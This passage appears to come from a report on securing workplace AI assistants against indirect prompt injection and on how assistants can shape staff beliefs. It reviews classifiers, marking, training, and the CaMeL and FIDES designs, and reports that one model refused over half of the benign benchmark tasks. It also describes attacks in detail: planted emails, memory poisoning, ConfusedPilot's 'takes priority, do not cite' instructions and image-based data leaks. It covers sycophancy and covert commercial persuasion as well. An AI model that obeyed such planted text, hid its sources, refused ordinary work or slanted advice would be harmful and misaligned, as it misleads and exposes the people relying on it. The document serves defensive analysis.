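A company can make thefts harder even if it cannot tell how often they happen. Classifiers and training are meant to stop planted instructions from working. Limiting the assistant's access keeps private data away from it, and limiting its outbound channels stops the data from getting out. Each approach targets one part of Willison's lethal trifecta.

Microsoft (2025) also separates probabilistic protections, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model does. A classifier that flags malicious-looking emails is probabilistic, and a rule against loading outside images is deterministic. The guarantee covers only what the rule blocks. Copilot's allowlist, for example, was deterministic and worked as written, but it allowed Teams and Bing, which passed the data on.

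### Detecting, marking and training

An injection classifier is a separate model that checks an email or file for planted instructions before the assistant uses it. Microsoft trained its classifier, Prompt Shields, on known attack techniques in several languages and keeps updating it. Gemini blocks a request if all of the material for it looks suspicious. If only some does, Gemini answers from the rest and, according to Google, notifies the user that it has excluded some content.

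A classifier that discards a suspicious file also discards whatever the employee needed from it. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports results from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while attackers plant text in the data it reads. Under attack, GPT-4o completed 61 per cent of its tasks with no protection and 32 per cent with a detector. The paper criticises the benchmark because some of the planted text overwrites information the task requires, so no agent could complete those tasks. This flaw lowers both figures but does not explain the gap between them.

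Classifiers missed the planted text in EchoLeak, ReLeak and Miggo's calendar attack because it resembled ordinary work. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) likewise reports that the most effective real attacks have come to resemble the tricks swindlers use on people. David C warns against filters that only block known bad phrases.

Developers can also mark outside text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request. Microsoft's version, Spotlighting, has three forms. The software can put a random marker before and after the text, insert a special character between all the words, or convert the text into an encoding the model can decode, such as base64. The system prompt then tells the model not to follow any instructions in the marked text. Microsoft says the forms differ in how easy they are to add, how well they work, and how much they interfere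 with the task.

Marking interferes with an agent's work much less than detection does. In the AgentDojo comparison, GPT-4o completed 61 per cent of its tasks without protection, 66 per cent with marked text, and 70 per cent when the software repeated the user's request after the outside text. Completion probably rose because an agent that ignores the planted text is more likely to finish its own job. But marking still relies on the model to respect the marks, and Ye and colleagues found that a passage's style could influence a model more than its role tags did.

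Developers try to train the model itself to resist planted instructions. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, a language model that OpenAI trained by trial and error to fool the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacker proposes a text to plant, and a simulator shows it how the agent would respond, including the agent's private reasoning. The attacker revises the text and tries again. In one attack it found, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

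Google follows a similar cycle for Gemini. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that staff catalogue each new attack, generate variants of it, and keep some variants out of the training data for testing. Gavish reports that training has made attacks succeed less often without making Gemini less efficient, but gives no figures.

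A model trained to be suspicious may refuse harmless work. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5 a version of AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, with no attacks, and the model refused 52 of the 97 tasks. They suspect it recognised the benchmark, in which case it might refuse less often in an office.

Attackers who adapt are the hardest test for all these methods. SecurityWeek reports that adapting the attack raised its success rate against Gemini 2.0's defences in 16 of 24 cases, and Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks that an automated system kept improving. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study whose attacks beat a combination of two training methods every time and got past 12 other probabilistic defences with similar ease.

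OpenAI answers that its own attacker can see the agent's private reasoning and outsiders cannot, so OpenAI can find many attacks first and make the rest harder. This is a reasonable argument for training, but it does not show that outsiders will stop finding new ones. Cato's researchers, for example, built three attacks using only what they learned from Copilot's refusals.

### Limiting what the assistant can reach

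A company can give the assistant narrower access than the employee has. For example, Microsoft lets administrators stop Copilot from summarising files with a given sensitivity label. If a company labelled the merger file this way, though, the deal team could not use Copilot on it either. The label also protects only the files that carry it, so if someone quotes the merger price in an unlabelled email, Copilot can still find it there.

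Microsoft advises developers to give agents few privileges and to remove each one after use. An assistant preparing a calendar briefing, for example, doesn't need to search the finance folder. These limits cause little inconvenience when the task is known in advance, but people value a general assistant partly because they don't have to specify beforehand what it will need.

A company could instead exclude external mail from retrieval, which removes one source of untrusted content and leaves the private data available. This might suit an internal legal team, but a sales team would lose the assistant's help with most of its correspondence. Untrusted content could also still arrive by other routes, such as uploaded files or the public enquiry form used in ForcedLeak.

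David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could summarise it, but it could not then search the mailbox or send anything, because the stranger could not. The Record notes that the proposer of one such solution admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". For example, an employee who wants help answering a supplier's question about delivery dates needs an assistant that can read the supplier's email and the company's records together.

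The participant-aware rule of Bhatt and colleagues is less drastic, because the assistant may still use any material that every recipient is allowed to see. It suits drafted replies, where the recipients are known, but would do less against EchoLeak. An employee who asks for a private summary is its only recipient, so the rule lets the assistant use everything that employee can read, and an image in the answer can send that data outside the company. To prevent this, the system would have to count the sender of every retrieved email as a participant, and most summaries of an inbox with both internal and external email would then contain almost no internal data.

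### Closing the outbound channels

Gemini does not display images from outside addresses. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) says that EchoLeak's image attack therefore does not affect Gemini. This is one of the least disruptive protections available, because the employee loses only some pictures. Gemini also replaces links that Google's Safe Browsing service flags as dangerous with a notice. That check is probably weaker against an address that an attacker has set up for a single theft, because the address has no bad reputation yet.

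Microsoft blocked data leaks through images in its assistants after Johann Rehberger reported one, and said in July 2025 that it also looks for variants of each reported flaw. SearchLeak and ReLeak later got data out through images. An attacker needs only one gap, so output cleaning has to recognise every way of writing a web address and run before the browser acts on the answer.

OpenAI checks the web addresses its agents open, to stop them from leaking user data through the address. It says this does not mean the page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions. OpenAI introduced a stricter protection, Lockdown Mode, in February 2026. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the mode limits ChatGPT to stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network, and turns off some features that OpenAI cannot give strong guarantees about. Stored copies can be out of date, which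 makes the mode a poor fit for checking information such as today's share price. It is meant for a small group of likely targets, such as executives and security teams.

#### The MATRA case study

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) shows how closing one channel can leave the risk unchanged. MATRA is a method for estimating the risks of a particular AI agent. In the hypothetical case study, a developer runs a booking service and uses OpenClaw to answer support emails. A malicious customer sends an email with hidden instructions in an attachment, hoping to obtain other customers' records.

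The theft requires the customer both to manipulate the agent and to get the data out. Van hamme and colleagues rate each route to these goals as low, moderate or high in likelihood. They take the easiest route to each goal, because an attacker would choose it, and then the lower of the two results, because the theft needs both goals:

likelihood = min(easiest manipulation, easiest way out)

Risk is likelihood times impact. With the grades numbered 1 to 3, the unprotected agent scores 3 for the likelihood of being manipulated and 3 for the likelihood of the data getting out. The impact of losing customer records is also 3, so the risk is 3 × 3 = 9, or "very high".

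The developer then runs the agent's commands in a sandbox with no network access, so they can no longer send data to an outside server. But the agent's email tool runs outside the sandbox, and the agent answers through Telegram, a messaging app that automatically fetches images in messages. Both routes still rate 3, so the easiest route is as easy as before and the risk is still 9.

The risk falls only when the developer adds two more controls: an allowlist of email recipients, and output cleaning that removes or rewrites addresses containing encoded data. Every way out then rates 1, and the risk is

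min(3, 1) × 3 = 3

which counts as "moderate". By the same formula, either control without the other would leave the risk at 9. Manipulation still rates 3 throughout, because a support agent has to read customers' emails.

These grades are expert judgements, and Van hamme and colleagues did not measure how often the attack would work. They also warn that grading the risk by the easiest route may underestimate it when several moderate routes combine. The case study is better evidence about how the channels relate than about the size of the risk.

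A recipient allowlist is also harder to write than the example suggests. The attacker is a customer, and a support agent has to be able to email customers. If the allowlist includes every customer, the agent can still send one customer's records to another. The developer needs a rule about which data may go to which person, and a list of addresses cannot express that.

#### Human approval

Many products ask the employee before acting. Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, for example, but the employee has to send it, and Gemini may ask before deleting a calendar event. Microsoft considers this very effective against leaks and, in its guidance, calls human approval the last line of defence.

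Approval requests interrupt people, and Kolluri and colleagues warn that those who see many of them start approving them without careful thought. Even careful reading would not have helped Alice. Designers also require approval only for steps they recognise as risky, which is how Rovo could send data out without approval.

### CaMeL and FIDES

Google DeepMind's CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES are designed on the assumption that a model may follow a planted instruction. They track where each piece of data came from, and ordinary software uses that record to restrict what the data may affect.

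CaMeL and FIDES both build on Willison's "dual LLM" pattern from 2023, which divides the work between a planner that chooses the actions without reading outside text and a quarantined model that reads outside text but has no tools. In CaMeL, the planner turns the user's request into a short Python program before it has seen any data. An interpreter runs this program, records the origin of every value and checks the company's policies before each tool call. Outside text can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it cannot add a step. FIDES plans one step at a time, so the planner can react to earlier results.

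Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, explain how FIDES handles email. Suppose an employee asks it to summarise the three newest emails and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails, from an outsider, contains an instruction to forward private mail.

1. FIDES labels the employee's request as trusted. The planner asks the mail tool for the three newest emails.
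2. The tool returns the emails. FIDES labels their text as untrusted, stores it under a name such as "emails-0", and gives the planner only that name. The planner never sees the outsider's instruction.
3. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise "emails-0". That model reads the instruction and may obey it, but without tools it can only write a bad summary. FIDES stores the summary under another name and labels it untrusted too.
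4. The planner asks to send the stored summary to the manager. FIDES checks where this decision came from. Both the action and the recipient came from the employee's request, so the message goes out.

If the planner had opened the emails itself, FIDES would have labelled the whole context untrusted. A later attempt to forward private mail to the outsider would have failed the check, however persuasive the instruction was.

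Some requests depend on what the emails contain, such as adding a calendar entry only if someone has asked for a meeting. The planner then needs an answer from the quarantined model, which FIDES can restrict to yes or no. An outsider might cause a false yes, but one bit is too little to carry an instruction.

#### Who may read the result

FIDES also labels data with the set of people who may read it. Anything made from several sources may go only to people who could read all of them. Suppose that the employee (E), the manager (M) and a lawyer (L) may all read the first email, only E and M the second, and only E and L the third. The permitted readers of the summary are

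{E, M, L} ∩ {E, M} ∩ {E, L} = {E}

so the manager is not entitled to it. The policy that Kolluri and colleagues describe for sending tools would still let the message go, because it accepts either a trusted decision to send or a set of recipients who may all read the data. The employee asked for the summary to go to the manager, and the policy assumes the employee meant it.

That assumption would not protect Alice, because she did ask for a reply to Bob. The decision to send is trusted, so the reply could include the date that reveals the revenue. Applying the reader check to every message would prevent this, but it would reduce the assistant's usefulness as much as participant-aware access control does.

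FIDES as tested would not have stopped EchoLeak's final step either. Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as harmless and check policies only before tool calls, but EchoLeak used an image in the answer. They note that FIDES can also check answers, which a company would need it to do wherever its assistant displays images or links.

#### Tests of FIDES

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The completion rates below were measured without attacks and averaged across the benchmark's four environments. The injection counts exclude cases that the benchmark scored incorrectly.

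| Agent | Successful injections | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 61% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 50% |

The policy checks stopped every attack, and the dual design restored some of the usefulness the checks had removed. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with policy checks grew from 8 points to 16. Many of the remaining failures were intended. For instance, some banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES is designed to prevent.

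The zero result depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every kind of field that the benchmark's attackers used. A company has to label its data without knowing where an attack will come from, and text from an outsider in its customer database may look like an internal record. FIDES also relies on its tools doing only what they are supposed to do. A policy that treated saving a file as harmless would not have blocked ReLeak's file attack.

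The formal guarantee is also incomplete, because it covers data that moves directly into a message but not what an outsider can infer from the assistant's choices. If the assistant replies only when a deal has been signed, the reply reveals the signing. Costa and colleagues accept this limit because a stricter rule would stop the assistant from taking almost any outside action after it had read something confidential.

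#### Fewer approvals

Kolluri and colleagues, also mostly at Microsoft, argue that such comparisons make FIDES look worse than it is. The ordinary agent's 84 per cent applies when it can act freely, whereas many real products require a person to approve every action that matters. They counted how many approvals each agent would need for the AgentDojo tasks it completed. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent needed about 48, the same agent with labels 32, and FIDES 19.

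The researchers' own design, PRUDENTIA, gives the planner information about the policies so that it can avoid breaking them. With the o3-mini model, it completed 59 per cent of tasks without any approval, compared with 50 per cent for FIDES and 24 per cent for the ordinary agent. With o4-mini, it needed about half as many approvals as FIDES but completed 73 per cent of tasks, compared with 76 per cent for FIDES.

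PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to vouch for a whole email. If a colleague's email lists ten tasks, the user approves the email once instead of approving each action. This saves effort, but it makes that one decision much more important, especially since an email can contain text the user cannot see. Kolluri and colleagues assumed in their tests that a person would catch any malicious request. They leave the design of the approval screen to future work.

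#### Several agents, and agents that use a screen

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent gives work to another. In their example, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. One agent reads the applicant database, which contains a planted instruction, and a coordinating agent passes the summary to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treats everything from the coordinator as its user's request, so its planner reads the planted instruction and the agent also emails the data to an outsider. Every agent ran CaMeL, but the label marking the text as untrusted was lost between them. Google's calendar agent had a similar weakness when it passed a planted event title to Gemini's main model.

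The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately and keeps the labels attached. The tests covered five models, with 949 attacks for each model and setting. On average, 12.9 per cent of the attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. In a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, ordinary CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by about 3 points more on average, and by less than 1 point more for the two strongest.

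Older models account for most of the 12.9 per cent. Without CaMeL, the attacks worked 36.1 per cent of the time on GPT-4.1, 1.5 per cent on Claude Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5. A company might reasonably ask why it should give up 13 points of usefulness to protect a model that already resists the attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues reply that GPT-5.5's zero may be specific to this set of attacks, because every leading model in a large test with adaptive attackers failed at least sometimes. GPT-5's much higher failure rate on the emails from Microsoft's contest supports this argument.

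Assistants that work by looking at a screen and clicking are harder to protect in this way. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose planner writes out every likely situation in advance. This took about 41 tool calls per plan, compared with 5 for AgentDojo, and the system kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. An outsider could not add steps to the plan but could make the system follow the wrong branch, for example with an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice. Policies help little here, because a click can do anything from closing a window to sending a file.

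Tallam and Miller (2025) object in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that CaMeL assumes the user's request is trustworthy. But SearchLeak and RovoBlast delivered the outsider's words as the employee's own request, and a system that labelled those words as trusted would have planned the theft itself. Tallam and Miller propose screening requests as well, which brings back a probabilistic filter at the start of the process.

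### Whether injection can be eliminated

Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have all said publicly that they expect to contain prompt injection, but none promises to eliminate it. In July 2025 Microsoft called indirect injection an inherent risk of language models and said that it designs its systems so that some injections can succeed without harming customers. In its guidance, Microsoft tells developers to assume that attacks will happen. It also describes FIDES as a way of "deterministically preventing" indirect injection. That description is compatible with the July statement if "preventing" refers to what the agent does, since an injection can still manipulate the quarantined model.

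OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It emphasizes finding attacks and training against them more than Microsoft does, and says that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees difficult. Its Lockdown Mode, introduced two months later, nevertheless relies on deterministic limits. Google's position, as Gavish put it in April 2026, is that injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Google combines classifiers and training with fixed rules about links, approvals and the order in which Gemini may use its tools. It can change these rules faster than it can retrain a model.

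In a post for the National Cyber Security Centre, David C advises developers to rely mainly on safeguards outside the model and to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection. The post also recommends logging failed tool calls, which may expose an attacker who is still refining an attack, though probably not one who has practised in private. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the post suggests that the system may not be a good use for a language model.

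## How an assistant can shape what staff believe

Safeguards outside the model can stop a planted instruction from sending company data to a stranger, but they do less to stop it from changing the assistant's answer. Even with FIDES, an employee may read and act on a bad summary that an outsider's text has shaped.

Influence risk, as defined earlier, is the risk that an assistant changes what staff believe or decide in ways they would not endorse if they knew the cause. Suppose a manager asks which of two firms should host the company's data, and the assistant recommends Firm A because it has a lower price and a shorter notice period. The manager would probably stand by the choice after learning this, so the advice is useful even if it reversed the manager's earlier opinion. But the manager would probably want to start again after learning that the recommendation came from a sentence Firm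 A had planted in the assistant's memory a month earlier.

Open persuasion is different because the manager knows why the material favors Firm A. A manager who reads Firm A's brochure, or asks the assistant for the best case for Firm A, can give that material less weight.

Influence is harder to distinguish from plain error, since nobody endorses a belief that rests on a misread number. The main difference is that influence favours the same side each time. An assistant that sometimes misreads prices will favour Firm A about as often as Firm B, and the contract will expose the mistake. An assistant can also influence staff using only true statements, by leaving out other true ones.

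An error that always leans one way is also a form of influence. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found that language models forecasting short-term stock returns extended recent trends too far, although individual stocks tend to reverse. The forecasts were also too optimistic, and their confidence intervals were too narrow. A finance team that relied on them could become overconfident without anyone intending it.

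El-Sayed and Brown (2024) distinguish between harm caused by the outcome of persuasion and harm caused by its process, and point out that existing safeguards concentrate on outcomes. If Firm A turns out to be the better host, the planted sentence hasn't led to a harmful outcome. The company still has a practical reason to object, because the same process could lead to a recommendation for a bad supplier next time.

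The influence can come from an outsider who plants content, the vendor, the employer, or habits of the model that nobody chose.

### Planted recommendations

In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described a practice they named AI Recommendation Poisoning. Some companies' websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. The researchers found buttons whose request also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. If the assistant complied, the instruction would stay in its memory and could affect answers weeks later.

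The researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found about 50 distinct requests of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All the companies were legitimate businesses, including one security vendor. The most aggressive requests included whole passages of marketing copy for the assistant to store. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools advertised to website owners as a way to gain a "presence in AI memory", much as other tools are advertised as a way to rank higher in search results.

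These figures are counts of attempts. Microsoft did not measure whether anyone's decision changed, and it does not say how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the entry. It also gives no total for the links it reviewed, so the 50 requests can't be turned into a rate. Results varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. Its story of a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud supplier because of a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical.

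The study is still good evidence that ordinary companies are trying to do this under their own names. The effect could also go beyond what they intend, because many of the websites have comment sections, and Microsoft warns that an assistant that trusts a site may also trust what strangers write in the comments.

Employees can look through an assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. Security teams can search email for assistant links containing words such as "remember". Copilot's audit log does not record changes to memory.

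Memory is attractive to an outsider because the assistant treats it as trusted. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026), a paper on planted social media content, notes that a poisoned entry affects every request that recalls it, for as long as the entry lasts. It also separates attacks in which the outsider writes directly to the memory store from those in which the assistant reads outside content and saves it itself. The second kind is more worrying for a company because the outsider needs no access to its systems.

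*MemoryDojo* (2026) tested planted text on five memory systems for AI agents. In one system, Mem0, the text entered memory in about 61 per cent of attempts, and in 77 per cent after the researchers tuned it to the way agents store memories. How often the planted text reached later tasks varied widely between systems, partly because they process entries differently between saving and retrieving them. A company therefore cannot judge how vulnerable its own assistant is from another product's result.

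Crude instructions can backfire. In *The Injection Paradox* (2026), researchers asked models to recommend wireless earbuds from 40 documents, one of which repeatedly ordered them to recommend a particular brand. Safety-trained models tended to suppress that brand instead. This should discourage marketers from giving blunt orders, but a dishonest competitor could exploit it by planting crude orders to recommend a rival. The models' reaction would also do little against a slanted review that contains no orders. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports blunt orders on real websites, including one telling AI systems to write a positive review of an Excel tutorial.

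### ConfusedPilot

The planted text can also be a false document inside the company. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this on Microsoft 365 Copilot with an invented clothing company. A regional manager's report gives quarterly jacket sales of $50.5 million, rising in all three areas, and recommends expansion. A saleswoman who wants to harm the business shares a false report that gives sales of $10.5 million, falling in all three areas, and recommends closing. The sales director then asks Copilot how jackets are selling.

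The false figures alone did not work. Copilot described both reports and linked to them, so the director could see that they conflicted. The researchers then wrote in the false report that it took priority over all other documents, and Copilot gave only the false figures and did not mention the real report. When they also added a sentence asking Copilot not to cite the document, Copilot left out the link as well. EchoLeak later used a similar instruction to hide a stranger's email.

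In the failed version, the director has a false report but also the means to reject it. The added sentence takes away those means by controlling what Copilot selects, so the attack involves more than bad data.

After the false report was deleted, Copilot kept using an indexed copy for a while, and its citation led to a page that no longer existed. If the director had saved Copilot's answer in a new document, the next employee who asked could have received the false figures from that document, under the director's name.

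RoyChowdhury and colleagues tested Copilot as it was in 2024, and no real director took part. They showed that a planted document could make Copilot give false answers and measured how long the document took to have an effect, but did not test whether anyone would believe the answers.

### The vendor and the employer

A vendor could make its assistant favour the vendor's own products or those of paying advertisers. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how well this might work. They had 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so someone choosing blindly would pick one 20 per cent of the time.

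| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with instructions to hide the persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

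Detection accuracy is the share of books a participant identified as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. Placement alone made little difference, but persuasion led to a rate nearly three times the search page's. The labels lowered that rate by 5.7 points, which could have been chance. Concealment made the chatbot less persuasive, but it was still clearly more effective than placement alone.

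The experiment also came close to directly testing the definition of influence risk. Participants could keep their book or take a dollar, and about 35 per cent kept the book. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. In the persuasion groups, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it, so most stood by their choice after learning about the sponsorship. However, people are more easily satisfied with a free novel than with a five-year hosting contract, and the test does not show that Microsoft or Google instructs its workplace assistant to persuade users this way.

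The employer has more legitimate control over the assistant than anyone else outside the vendor. It may tell the assistant to recommend approved suppliers, and most staff would accept that if they knew. They might object if the employer secretly told the assistant to play down the drawbacks of a reorganisation. The two instructions are equally easy to write, but they differ in whether staff would accept the reason for them.

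There is little direct evidence on employers. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) sets out an experiment in which participants play city managers who make a forecast, receive advice from a company AI, a personal AI or a human expert, and then revise their forecast. One part compares the company AI's unadjusted advice with advice adjusted to counteract the outside source. An employer that expects staff to consult another chatbot might be tempted to make such adjustments. Even if forecasts improved on average, a manager who mistook the adjusted figure for the assistant's real estimate could reasonably feel misled.

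### The model's own habits

A model can favour one side without anyone having planned it, because training leaves it with habits of selection, framing and agreement. One biased answer proves little, since a small change in the request might reverse it. *IssueBench* (2025) deals with this by combining 212 political issues, each framed in three ways, with 3,916 templates taken from real writing requests:

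212 × 3 × 3,916 = 2,490,576 prompts

If a model writes negatively about AI regulation across thousands of these requests, the wording of any one request cannot explain the pattern. An employee who asks for a single briefing sees one fluent page and has no others to compare it with.

Framing can change with the purpose of the request. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) pairs academic questions with practical ones on the same subject. Models were less cautious about cause and effect when the request was for practical advice. In one pair, the academic question describes firms whose investment returns rose after they adopted AI, and asks whether AI improved their decisions. The practical question asks how to explain the benefits of AI so that an investment committee will approve it. Some of the drop in caution in this pair reflects what the user wanted, because the practical question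 asks for a persuasive case. But the committee members who read the resulting document did not ask for a persuasive case, and they may not know that the caution is missing.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with the user's opinion. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, examined it in strategic, tactical and operational business decisions. They conclude that AI can detect ambiguities that managers might overlook, but that its limitations require human oversight. Sycophancy is a particular problem before a meeting, because if three managers each consult the assistant and it tells each of them they are right, they arrive more confident without being better informed.

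However, models don't always give way when users challenge them. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts. When consultants questioned an answer, GPT-4 supplied more statistics to support it. If they persisted, it apologised and flattered them but kept its conclusion, even when the conclusion was wrong.

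Walsh's article describes the model's tactics but not how much the consultants' beliefs changed. GPT-4 is also an old model. But the study exposes a weakness in the common safeguard of having an employee check the assistant's work by questioning it. The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat.

### Experiments on summaries

A summary can change opinions just by what it includes and leaves out. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 US adults a mock page of search results on raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones. Some participants also saw a 100-word AI summary that covered only the benefits or only the harms. The summary added no information to the page, so any effect had to come from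 what it selected and emphasised.

Participants then rated the subject on six-point scales. Researchers often express such effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary:

d = (average with summary − average without) / standard deviation

Summaries of benefits made attitudes 0.375 points more favourable (d = 0.25), and summaries of harms made them 0.398 points less favourable (d = 0.27). If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.25 means that a random person who saw a benefit summary would be more favourable than a random person who did not about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the summary had no effect.

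The summaries had weaker effects on what people intended to do. Harm summaries changed intentions and support for policies, but benefit summaries had no clear effect on either when tested separately. Harm summaries changed attitudes more when they appeared at the top of the page than in the middle. Benefit summaries had a larger effect on people who knew less about the subject, and people with more trust in AI were generally easier to influence.

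Participants could not click on the results, and they answered immediately after reading. The researchers also made the summaries one-sided on purpose, so the effect they measured is probably larger than that of an ordinary summary.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested what happens when people see the original material as well as an AI summary. They asked 278 people to imagine buying each of four Amazon products at a friend's request. Participants rated each product three times on a five-point scale: after reading its description, after reading either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and after reading the other. The researchers made positive and negative versions of each summary by reversing its judgements, so both versions covered the same features.

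On average, a summary moved attitudes 0.64 points in its own direction, and negative summaries had more effect than positive ones. When the summary and the reviews agreed, there was no clear difference in their influence. When they conflicted, the reviews outweighed the summary, moving attitudes further by

0.102 + 0.589 ≈ 0.69 points

The summary had a strong effect when it came first and a much weaker one when it came after the reviews. The reviews had about the same effect in either position, so they could correct a first impression the summary had created.

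People underestimated the summaries' effect. In about 28 per cent of cases, the summary influenced a participant more than the reviews did, but the participant ranked the reviews as more helpful. The reverse happened in about 5 per cent. Participants ranked the sources by helpfulness, and a source can influence someone who finds it unhelpful, so the rankings only indirectly measure whether participants knew what had influenced them. Still, the result suggests that an employee's scepticism about AI is weak evidence that they are unaffected by it.

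The result about reviews is encouraging for a company only if its staff open the documents that a summary is based on. Workplace assistants usually show the summary first and link to the sources, and many employees ask for a summary to avoid reading the sources.

### Writing assistants

An assistant that helps someone write can also affect what they think. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The others received suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. An employer or vendor could add a similar hidden instruction to a workplace assistant.

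People with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side in a given sentence. In a survey afterwards, their opinions had also shifted. Of those who wrote alone, 35 per cent said social media was good for society, compared with 45 per cent of those whose assistant favoured it. The effect sizes were 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, slightly below those for the search summaries.

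Laziness explains only part of the result. Participants wrote 63 per cent of the sentences entirely themselves, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the post wrote more in line with the assistant's side. When the suggestions opposed their own view, 30 per cent of participants recognised that they were unbalanced, and only 10 per cent did when the suggestions supported it. Jakesch and colleagues call this influence "latent persuasion", because the model may produce one view more often than others without anyone having designed a message.

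The researchers considered several explanations for the change in participants' opinions. The assistant might have supplied new arguments, but then opinions should have shifted gradually during the task, and the posts favoured the assistant's side from the first sentence. Participants might have wanted to please the assistant, though their comments gave little sign of this. They might also have inferred their opinions from what they had just written.

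A larger experiment by Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues, published in March 2026, casts some doubt on the last explanation. According to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*, more than 2,500 people wrote short essays on subjects such as standardised tests in schools and voting rights for felons, and some of them saw suggestions that were secretly biased. Scientific American reports that opinions shifted even among people who did not use the suggested text, so reading the suggestions seems to have been enough. Warning participants about the bias, before or after the task, did not reduce the effect.

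An assistant can also influence colleagues who never used it. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) found that AI help changes how readers see a writer and the writer's views. A manager who reads an employee's AI-assisted memo may therefore misjudge how strongly the employee supports a proposal.

### When warnings work

In at least one other setting, people made slightly fewer errors when warned. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants judged whether samples contained more dark or more light cells. A simulated AI gave the wrong answer for samples that were 60 per cent dark. While they had its help, participants made errors on those samples 35 per cent of the time without a warning and 32 per cent with one. People working alone made errors 4 per cent of the time.

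The warning made more difference in a second phase, which tested whether people had acquired the AI's bias. The error rate was 24 per cent without a warning, 15 per cent with one, and 6 per cent for those who had never had help. The warning probably helped because participants could look at the cells and see that the AI was wrong, whereas someone writing about voting rights has no equivalent way to check.

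Knowing an assistant's biases or the interests it serves may also help staff resist its influence. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT argued against people's misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when they saw it as politically biased. That is a drawback when the chatbot is right, as it was meant to be here. The "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment also disclosed an interest but had little effect, so disclosure is not a dependable protection.

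### From shoppers and the public to staff

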